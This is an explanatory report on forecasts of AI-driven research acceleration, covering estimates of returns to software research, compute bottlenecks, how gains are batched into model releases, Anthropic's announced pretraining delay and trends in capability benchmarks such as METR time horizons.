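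At the median inputs, progress accelerates only slightly after the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to about 11 days. The next doubling takes only about 3% less time. Because *r* falls as software approaches its ceiling, the intervals start to lengthen once software has improved by a few powers of ten. The median case is therefore mostly a large change of slope, with only a brief period of shrinking intervals.

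The median *r* of 1.2 comes from applying several judgements to the 1.4 for image recognition. That figure doubles to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable systems, then rises to 4 to account for improvements made after pretraining. It falls to 3 because the computing power for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer pick easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen by the time full automation arrives. Without the doubling, the final figure would be about 0.6, which is below the threshold.

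The simulation gives a 57% chance that at least three years of overall AI progress, measured at recent rates, will happen within one year, and an 18% chance that at least ten years will. For four months, the chances are 41% and 12%. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so getting three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. In a version where automation arrives gradually and the inputs are more favourable, the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%.

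Davidson and Houlden advise taking no more than the first digit of these results seriously. The ceiling is especially uncertain, since they estimated it partly by comparing AI training with human learning and guessing how far both could improve. Because the model fixes the supply of chips, its results underestimate progress if companies keep buying more. But AI systems that arrive before full automation may already have made the easy improvements, leaving less for the simulated researchers to find.

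### Experiments also need computing power

The main objection to these models is that a company with a million artificial researchers might have enough research compute to test only a few of their ideas. The more that extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, the weaker this objection is.

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given combination of inputs produces. The inputs here are research compute, *K*, and thinking, *L*, whether people or AI systems do it. The Cobb–Douglas function is

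research output = *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*),

where *γ* lies between 0 and 1 and measures the importance of compute. If *γ* is one half and *K* stays fixed, 100 times as much thinking produces 10 times as much research. More thinking always helps, but by less and less.

A constant-elasticity production function is more general than Cobb–Douglas, which fixes the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, at 1. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company trying to keep its costs down raises its ratio of compute to researchers by *σ*%. When *σ* is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, like cars and drivers.

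The table shows how much research output rises when compute stays fixed, with equal weight on both inputs.

| *σ* | Output with 100 times the thinking | Output with 10,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 times | 2,550 times |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 times | Just under 2 times |

In the last row, even an infinite number of artificial researchers could at most double output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions under which self-improvement becomes explosive. If compute and thinking are substitutes, *r* must still exceed 1. Under Cobb–Douglas, *r* multiplied by 1 − *γ*, the share that thinking contributes, must exceed 1. If compute and thinking are complements, each improvement must make the next proportional improvement easier to find. Whitfill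 and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over this period, the price of computing power fell steeply relative to wages. If companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, compute and labor look like substitutes.

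By this method, Whitfill and Wu found a *σ* of 2.58, well into the range where an explosion is possible. They then tried a second version in which only experiments close to the size of a frontier model count. Frontier models had grown so quickly that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing power got cheaper. This version gave a *σ* of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value near zero would make experiments and thinking almost perfect complements.

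The data cannot settle which version is right. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of their training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run, so the second version tries to measure the effect of an input that does not vary in the data. Even the ratio for 2024 is in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs. The result that compute and thinking are substitutes also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu changed the calculation, *σ* fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to make them complements.

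The two versions differ over whether small experiments are good enough. Forethought argues that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a system the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, they could run far more experiments of that size with the same chips. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI systems could design experiments more carefully, catch errors before the experiments run and stop unpromising ones early. They could also concentrate on improvements that need little compute, such as better prompts and harnesses.

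If the experiments that matter must be close to frontier size, more efficient training does not allow more of them. An improvement that doubles what the research chips can do also doubles what the training chips can do, so the frontier size grows by the same factor as the capacity for experiments. Whitfill and Wu's model assumes that experiments must be this large. Learning to draw reliable conclusions from smaller experiments would relax the limit, but only while the conclusions kept improving or the experiments kept shrinking.

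Some algorithms may also be useful only on a large scale. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms improve capability only up to a limit set by training compute. Automated research could then produce excellent algorithms that bring no improvement until the company has more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a less pessimistic reading of the historical record, in which researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because their companies kept adding chips, and might find different ones if that growth stopped. The time needed for long training runs is a separate constraint.

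### Epoch AI's case for experiments

Epoch AI has argued that the estimates of *r*, several of which are its own, rest on data and assumptions too weak to settle the question. Measuring research input by counting papers on language models misses ideas borrowed from other fields. The transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a technique inspired by work on image recognition. Counts of staff and compute at AI companies leave out academic research. For research output, researchers often have only one average rate of improvement, so they have to assume the rate was constant.

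The model comes from the study of whole economies, where research inputs and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Applying it to an intelligence explosion assumes that it still holds when research effort grows by many powers of ten. It sets no hard limit on how much work researchers can do at the same time, so in the model a sudden, enormous increase in their number produces enormous progress almost at once, whereas real researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Most versions also treat AI systems as becoming more numerous, while an intelligence explosion is usually thought to involve systems becoming smarter.

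In another calculation, Epoch AI used growth rates for staff and compute at OpenAI and got an *r* of about 0.96. From OpenAI's spending, it estimated that compute makes up about two thirds of the research input. Under a Cobb–Douglas model with a fixed supply of chips, the return to thinking alone is therefore only a third of *r*, or about 0.3. The same reduction puts all of Epoch AI's estimates for different kinds of AI software below 1.

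Estimates of how much the compute objection matters differ widely. Davidson and Houlden lower *r* by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when experimental compute stops growing, while Epoch AI's Cobb–Douglas calculation lowers it by two thirds. Using the larger reduction in Davidson and Houlden's chain of adjustments would bring their median from 1.2 to about 0.5. That difference is large enough to change the conclusion, although the two calculations define some quantities differently.

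Epoch AI proposes experiments to narrow the uncertainty. A company could give randomly chosen research teams different compute budgets and measure how much each team improves an algorithm. Other tests could separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms, or check whether improvements found in small models still work in large ones. The most informative experiments would be at the frontier, and few organisations have the computing power to run them.

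### How close is the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues extend the model to the present, when AI does only part of the research. They ask whether acceleration could be self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue with no growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. This requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1: *r*, how much an increase in AI capability raises research effort, and how much an increase in software efficiency raises capability.

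Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across existing models, each doubling of training compute is associated with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume the same for each doubling of software efficiency. They set *r* to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both appeared to have been tripling each year. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

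Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI in a survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year of models, and they expect the gain per point to be rising.

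The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues took their tripling of efficiency from a 2024 study of pretraining alone, but they also cite a later estimate of tenfold a year for the entire process of building a model. Using that figure in their formula, with everything else unchanged, raises *r* to 2.1 and lowers the threshold from their estimate of 9% to about 7%. Research inputs may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

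In a July note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft (METR, 2026). They add that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback from AI to AI research, feedback strong enough to make growth itself accelerate, or research that no longer needs people. One person can therefore say truthfully that it has already begun and another that it has not. The authors found no overwhelming evidence that a bottleneck will stop an acceleration, and could not rule out a long and rapid one.

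The paper also shows how an acceleration could begin and then stop. Suppose running a model involves two processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute use to zero, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to help more with some parts of the work than with others. They suggest that it may help most where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) similarly compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the harvest but reaches only the low-hanging fruit.

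A spurt could also be real but narrow. AI systems might become much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at work whose results are hard to judge. Index scores based on coding and mathematics could then rise faster and faster while most of the economy changed little.

More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data and so counteracts the bottlenecks. A company could therefore increase its supply of compute, which the Forethought models treat as fixed. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic feedback loop to be slower than the one within AI research. Limited electricity, a shortage of capital and local opposition to data centres could slow it further.

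### Erdil's scepticism

Ege Erdil used to help run Epoch AI and co-wrote its survey of methods for estimating *r*. Forethought reports that in 2025 Erdil and Matthew Barnett were sceptical that an explosion based on software alone would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden expect at least several orders of magnitude.

The difference has a large effect on timing. One power of ten is only about 3.3 doublings, so in the earlier example with an *r* of 2, the intervals would shrink from 6 months to 4.2 and then 3.0, and the acceleration would end soon afterwards. Erdil and Barnett's position is therefore compatible with a short run of shrinking intervals, but they disagree with Forethought about how many there would be.

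*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, by the podcaster Patel (2026), summarises a November debate between Erdil and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that the gap between 20% and 50% was not huge, and that either probability was high enough to justify serious planning.

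### Smooth curves and uneven arrivals

In all these models, software improves along a smooth curve. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that they treat some quantities as growing continuously when they would really grow in small steps, and Davidson and Houlden list smooth trends among the limitations of their simulation. A growth spurt changes the average pace, but progress remains smooth during and after it. The models therefore predict how long a doubling should take on average, but not how much individual intervals will differ from that average.

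Random variation in the timing of discoveries could easily hide an acceleration. Suppose that *r* is 2 and each doubling comes from a single discovery that arrives at random. The average wait falls from 6 months for the first discovery to 4.2 for the second, but there is still a 41% chance that the second wait will be longer, compared with 50% if there were no acceleration. With Davidson and Houlden's median *p* of 0.3, the average second wait falls only to 5.4 months, and the chance that it will be longer than the first rises to 47%.

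## Why faster research can still deliver gains in batches

Gains can arrive unevenly while research speeds up, partly by chance and partly because of how companies build models. Researchers make findings all year, but many have no visible effect until their company trains and releases a new model that incorporates a large number of them at once.

### From a finding to a release

Suppose a researcher finds that a different mix of training data improves a small model. After the mix passes tests on larger models, the team combines it with other recent findings. Two methods that each save 20% of the computation save 36% together if they work independently, but less if they correct the same weakness.

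At the end of March, the company settles on a combination and starts pretraining a large model. The run lasts three months and costs too much to restart for every new idea. The base model then goes through reinforcement learning and other training in July and safety testing in August. The company releases the model on 1 September.

These dates are invented, but the length of the run is realistic. Tom Davidson's research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) put training runs for the best models at about three months and the time between frontier releases at one to two years.

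In this example, the effect of a finding made in late March becomes public about five months later. A finding made in early April misses the run. If the company starts a run every six months, the April finding isn't used until October, and its effect becomes public the following March, 11 months after the discovery. The effects of two findings made a week apart can therefore become public half a year apart.

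Companies can release upgrades based on some findings without waiting for the next pretraining run, because a better harness or another round of reinforcement learning can improve an existing base model.

### What batching does to the numbers

Suppose that each finding is worth one unit of capability and that all findings have to wait for a new base model.

| Situation | Findings per month | Months between models | Size of each step | Average gain per month |
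|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Research doubles in speed | 2 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| The cycle takes half as long | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| No new base model for two years | 1 | 24 | 24 | 1 |

If research doubles in speed while the training cycle stays the same length, each new model improves on the last by twice as much, but models come out no more often. Halving the cycle without speeding up research would make models come out twice as often but leave the average rate of progress unchanged. Anyone who looked only at release dates would miss the acceleration in the first case and see a false one in the second, because the intervals between models can depend more on a company's training cycle than on the speed of its research.

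The two-year wait ends with a step of 24 units, four times the usual size, even though research never sped up. OpenAI may have built up a backlog of about two years before its recent acceleration in pretraining.

Batching also delays the evidence that research has sped up. If research doubles in speed in April, the model released in September contains none of the extra findings, because the company chose that model's methods in March. The first larger improvement comes the following March.

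Regular research can also look irregular. Suppose an observer counts every 6 units of progress as one gain. If progress comes in steps of 12 units every six months, two gains arrive on the same day and the next two arrive six months later, so the intervals alternate between zero and six months. Their coefficient of variation is 1, the same as for random arrivals, even though the company makes a finding every two weeks.

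If findings arrive at random, the steps still come at regular dates but vary in size. A batch that contains six findings on average will typically differ from that average by about 41%. One large step after a small one is therefore weak evidence that research has sped up.

Automated research adds a feedback loop. Suppose each new base model doubles the speed of research as soon as the company starts using it. Successive steps are then 6, 12, 24 and 48 units, but they still come six months apart, so the acceleration isn't visible in the release dates.

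When several companies compete, batches are harder to see in the field's best score than in a single company's record. If four equally good companies each release a model every six months, at evenly spaced dates, the best score in the field rises by 1.5 units every six weeks.

### Training time as a limit

Retraining could also slow automated research down. When AI systems discover a better pretraining method, only successors trained with it become more capable. If each generation takes three months to train and must finish before the next can start, there can be at most four generations a year, however fast the systems do research.

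In Forethought's report on AI research automation, Eth and Davidson suggest several ways to improve AI without a long training run. Companies could develop better prompts and harnesses, which requires little compute for experiments. They could also rely on short rounds of further training or find ways to modify parts of existing models.

Companies could also use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. The length of a run is partly an economic choice that depends on the price of computing power and the value of finishing early. If models go out of date within weeks, finishing early becomes much more valuable. Eth and Davidson accept that all these approaches might fail, or might not sustain progress for long.

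In the separate note on retraining, Davidson estimates how much it would delay acceleration. Without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the company must also halve the length of its training runs. It can do this with one more doubling of efficiency, which lets it train an equally capable model with half the computation. That makes six doublings instead of five, so the pace of progress takes about 20% longer to double.

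Retraining matters more when progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would raise the requirement to two. In slower scenarios, an extra doubling makes little difference. The median inputs in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, for example, imply a requirement of about 20.

This estimate assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also built a spreadsheet model for the case where full automation arrives while runs are still long. The table gives the number of months until software efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

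| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 30 days | With retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, but does not prevent it. The version with retraining spends half its computing power on training, so part of the slowdown comes from having only half left for research, not from waiting for a run to finish. That version also retrains the AI continuously, so capability rises smoothly, whereas a company that trains each model from scratch would see progress in steps.

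Longer tasks could make training runs longer. In reinforcement learning, a model usually has to finish an attempt before anyone can score it. Suppose training requires 1,000 rounds of attempts, one after another. The rounds take about a week if each attempt takes ten minutes, and about 11 months if each takes eight hours. Extra chips allow more attempts at once, but they do not remove the wait for each attempt to finish.

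Eth and Davidson saw signs in early 2025 that the training that follows pretraining was becoming longer and more important, though it still took much less time than pretraining. But tasks that take people longer need not lengthen training in proportion, since a model may finish them much faster. Companies can also score parts of a task separately, or train on short tasks and hope the skills carry over to long ones.

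### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Some methods help more in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes text one token at a time. At a scale of 10^15 arithmetic operations, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computation as the transformer to reach the same loss. At 3 × 10^16 operations, it needed 26 times as much. The transformer's advantage grew about fourfold without any new idea, because the training runs were 30 times as large.

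If the trend continues up to 10^23 operations, the total gain in efficiency is more than 20,000-fold. A newsletter post from Epoch AI attributes most of this gain to only two changes: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and "Chinchilla rebalancing", which gets better results from the same computation by training a smaller model on more text. The other improvements in the study added little, and their benefits did not grow with scale.

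If a handful of methods account for much of measured progress, the timing of gains depends heavily on when companies build larger models. A method might look minor in a small test but greatly improve a large model years later. If a company uses several such methods in the same training run, their gains arrive together in one large step, even if researchers discovered them at very different times.

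Small tests can also overestimate an idea's value. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas may help only larger models. Training a model to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time with GPT-2, released in 2019, but became important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Automated researchers might therefore collect thousands of promising results from small models and have to wait for a large run to learn which ones matter.

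Most estimates of *r*, the returns to software research, attribute all software progress to research effort. If some of that progress came from using the same methods in larger runs, these estimates are too high, and an explosion on a fixed supply of chips is less likely.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. None of the study's training runs used more than 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure assumes that a trend holds up to 100,000 times that scale. Even if it does, the gain works out to 2.23-fold a year, while Epoch AI guesses in its newsletter that software efficiency has been improving about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold.

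Larger runs also cannot explain why capabilities kept improving during a year when training compute grew little. Better data is a more likely cause, according to the newsletter. Patel and Han's experiments support this, showing a larger gain from data than from model designs. Better data might allow steadier progress, unless its benefits also depend on scale.

### Work that stays at human speed

Automation can speed up most of a research project and still leave people with a part that takes as long as before. If people do a share *h* of the work at the old speed and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

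1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*).

The table shows the result when 10% of the work stays at human speed.

| Speed of the automated 90% | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times |
| Unlimited | 10 times |

If ten days of a 100-day project require human work, the project still takes ten days even if AI finishes everything else instantly. Adding staff may not help, because one person may have to make a decision before anyone can start the next part. Experiments that have to wait for chips limit the speed in a similar way.

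Automating the last tenth of the work can speed up research more than automating the previous four tenths. Suppose that AI works 100 times as fast as people. If a company goes from automating half of the work to automating 90%, its research speeds up from twice the original speed to 9.2 times. Automating the last 10% raises that to 100 times.

This would be an increase in the rate of progress, but with new releases every six months, the public would first notice it as one unusually large improvement. The improvements in later releases would also be large.

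People still do some of the work that could limit the pace of research. *Technical primer* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects AI systems also propose and test their own ideas, but people set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

AI could take over the remaining human work gradually or suddenly, depending on how similar the parts of that work are. It might take over judgement a little at a time, starting with routine decisions. Reducing the human share from 10% to 5% would raise the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 20 times, and further reductions would raise it more. But if all the remaining decisions require one skill that AI systems lack, a single new model might take over most of them at once. A company could also decide to skip some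 human checks, which would speed up research before AI was good enough to do those checks.

### Deliberate delay

Companies can also slow down on purpose. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, took some steps in this direction that autumn.

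In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic mainly wanted to better secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports that Anthropic will postpone the run further if necessary, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

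As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving the capabilities of later models. Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

In the batching example, a six-week delay lengthens one interval from 6 months to 7.5. Research continues during the delay, so the next step also grows, from 6 units to 7.5. The public waits longer for the model, but most of the research time is not lost.

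The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its own model of AI progress to estimate the effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median results:

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
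| A 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later |

The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week pretraining delay partly because it applies repeatedly. Each time, the company's researchers have to work with older models for two more weeks, and the lost time adds up. The pretraining delay happens once, and researchers can keep using their best existing models during it.

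Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low and calls the estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait highly uncertain. The estimates are also for a wait that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A rule limited to major new models would probably have less effect.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, because losing six weeks could erase much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor while barely changing the date when dangerous capabilities arrive.

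Delays can also happen after training. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, programs that detect harmful requests. The company had separately limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. A pause in public releases lengthens the intervals in any record based on release dates, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, even if the company's researchers are already using the new models.

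Outsiders may not be able to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary gap between training runs. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on further training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the company if it were using the public statement as cover.

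## Public measures of AI capability since 2019

Public measures record what AI models can do when companies release them. They cannot show when researchers made the discoveries behind a model, but some go back far enough to test whether the average rate of progress has changed. Most of these show faster progress since about 2024. It is harder to tell whether progress is still speeding up, partly because the tests are now too easy for the best models.

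### One straight line or two

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which scores programs that models write to classify data. Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which represents a constant rate of progress. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models (models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer) and one for all other models. Most of the rest curved upwards, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

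A more flexible curve usually fits past data better, even if it is useless for forecasting. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date and compared the forecast for the next six months with the models that companies released. It then added one more data point and repeated the test. For the ECI, the first round used data up to June 2024.

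More frequent releases can look like faster progress because they produce many small records in a short period. To check for this, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. In one version, straight lines connect each record to the next and the analysis uses a value for every day, so a burst of minor releases gets no extra weight. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and then improved about two to three times as fast. But on any single measure, several of the upward-bending curves also predicted well. The data are good evidence that the rate of progress rose, but they cannot show whether it rose once or keeps rising. Using two lines also benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster in early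 2024 would not have known to give reasoning models their own line.

### The size of the 2024 break

Epoch AI later repeated the ECI analysis with data from 1 September 2026 and reported that the best score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The published trend lines also show the size of the jump separately from the change in slope. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other line at about 132.6. The difference of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate.

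By 9 June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the old line would have been. Most of that gap, 13.5 points, came from the steeper slope, and the other 4.7 came from the jump. But Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the reasoning line also reflects anything else that changed after that date.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. Alternatively, progress may have accelerated but the data are too sparse to show it, because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

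The three measures that accelerated depend heavily on programming and mathematics, so they are not independent evidence about AI in general. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check many of the answers. Progress may have sped up less in work that is harder to check.

The 2024 break is also poor evidence that automated research speeds up progress, since it came before AI systems did much of the research at AI companies, and new training methods are enough to explain it. Two later breaks are more relevant. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines one at Anthropic in late 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026.

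### How quickly the time horizon doubles

METR's time horizons cover a longer period than the ECI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes.

Progress was already faster than that average. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Greenblatt also noted that there had been no very large jumps in progress, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

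In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, because the latest models alone change a long-run average slowly. For models released since 2024, it was about half as long. METR published another update on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information in reporting that the latest doubling time is roughly 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

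| Period or estimate | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| 2024 | About 6 months |
| 2025, up to August | About 4.5 months |
| Since 2024, estimated in January 2026 | About 3.5 months |
| Estimate of November 2026 | About 3.6 months |

The estimates in the first four rows cover overlapping periods and use different sets of tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the intervals are shrinking. The last two rows are nearly the same. If the doubling time stayed near 3.5 months throughout 2026, the horizon grew quickly but at a steady exponential rate. But a fitted trend averages over many models, so it might not show a change in the last few months.

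A post on the forum LessWrong in early 2026 predicted that growth in horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027 and eventually return to a doubling every seven months. It argued that companies had at first used only a small share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could expand that use much faster than their total supply. Once reinforcement learning took up a large share, it could grow only about as fast as the total. The gains from the fast years would remain. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months makes horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months would.

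The November figure shows no sign of that slowdown. The forecast could still be right, because it allowed for the main change to come in 2027, but either the growth in reinforcement learning has lasted longer than expected or another source of progress has replaced it.

### Why the newest models are hard to measure

Estimates of a model's time horizon become very uncertain when it can complete nearly all the available tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher, describes how this affected one forecast. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before it. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

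This range makes the interval between the two models almost useless for measuring speed. On the central estimates, the horizon doubled in about 56 days, but the doubling time was about 18 months if the true figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, and 19 days if it was 66 hours. The range of doubling times would be even wider if it included the uncertainty in the older model's horizon.

The measurements are uncertain partly because METR had few very long tasks and, for many of them, estimated how long people would take instead of timing them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning from May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Testing a model takes at least one to two weeks, and METR did not test every important release. An August copy of the page still listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and its most recent addition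 was from 8 May. A gap in METR's graph can therefore reflect METR's workload rather than a pause in AI progress.

Errors in the human times affect the length of a horizon more than its growth rate. If METR overestimates the time for every task by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time is unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treated human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The check did not test for bias from METR timing more skilled people on the harder tasks. If that happened, its time estimates for those tasks would be too low, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

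*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), covers capabilities relevant to AI research and the growing difficulty of measuring them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

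Longer tasks therefore solve only part of the problem. METR can automatically score a task of any length if it ends with a program that either works or fails. If a task ends with a proposed research direction, experts have to judge the result and may disagree, so each measurement takes longer and is less certain. Tasks that need this kind of judgment are also among those that matter most for whether AI systems can take over the AI research that humans still do.

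### Intervals between record-setting models

The ECI data include the release date of every model that set a new record, so they can show how evenly the records were spaced. The table lists every record in the September data from Gemini 2.5 Pro onward.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Days since last record | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.63 | | |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.06 | 16 | 2.43 |
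| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.51 | 55 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 58 | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.29 | 61 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | 42 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | 23 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 | 56 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 | 28 | 2.33 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 | 49 | 3.16 |
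| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | 47 | 0.77 |

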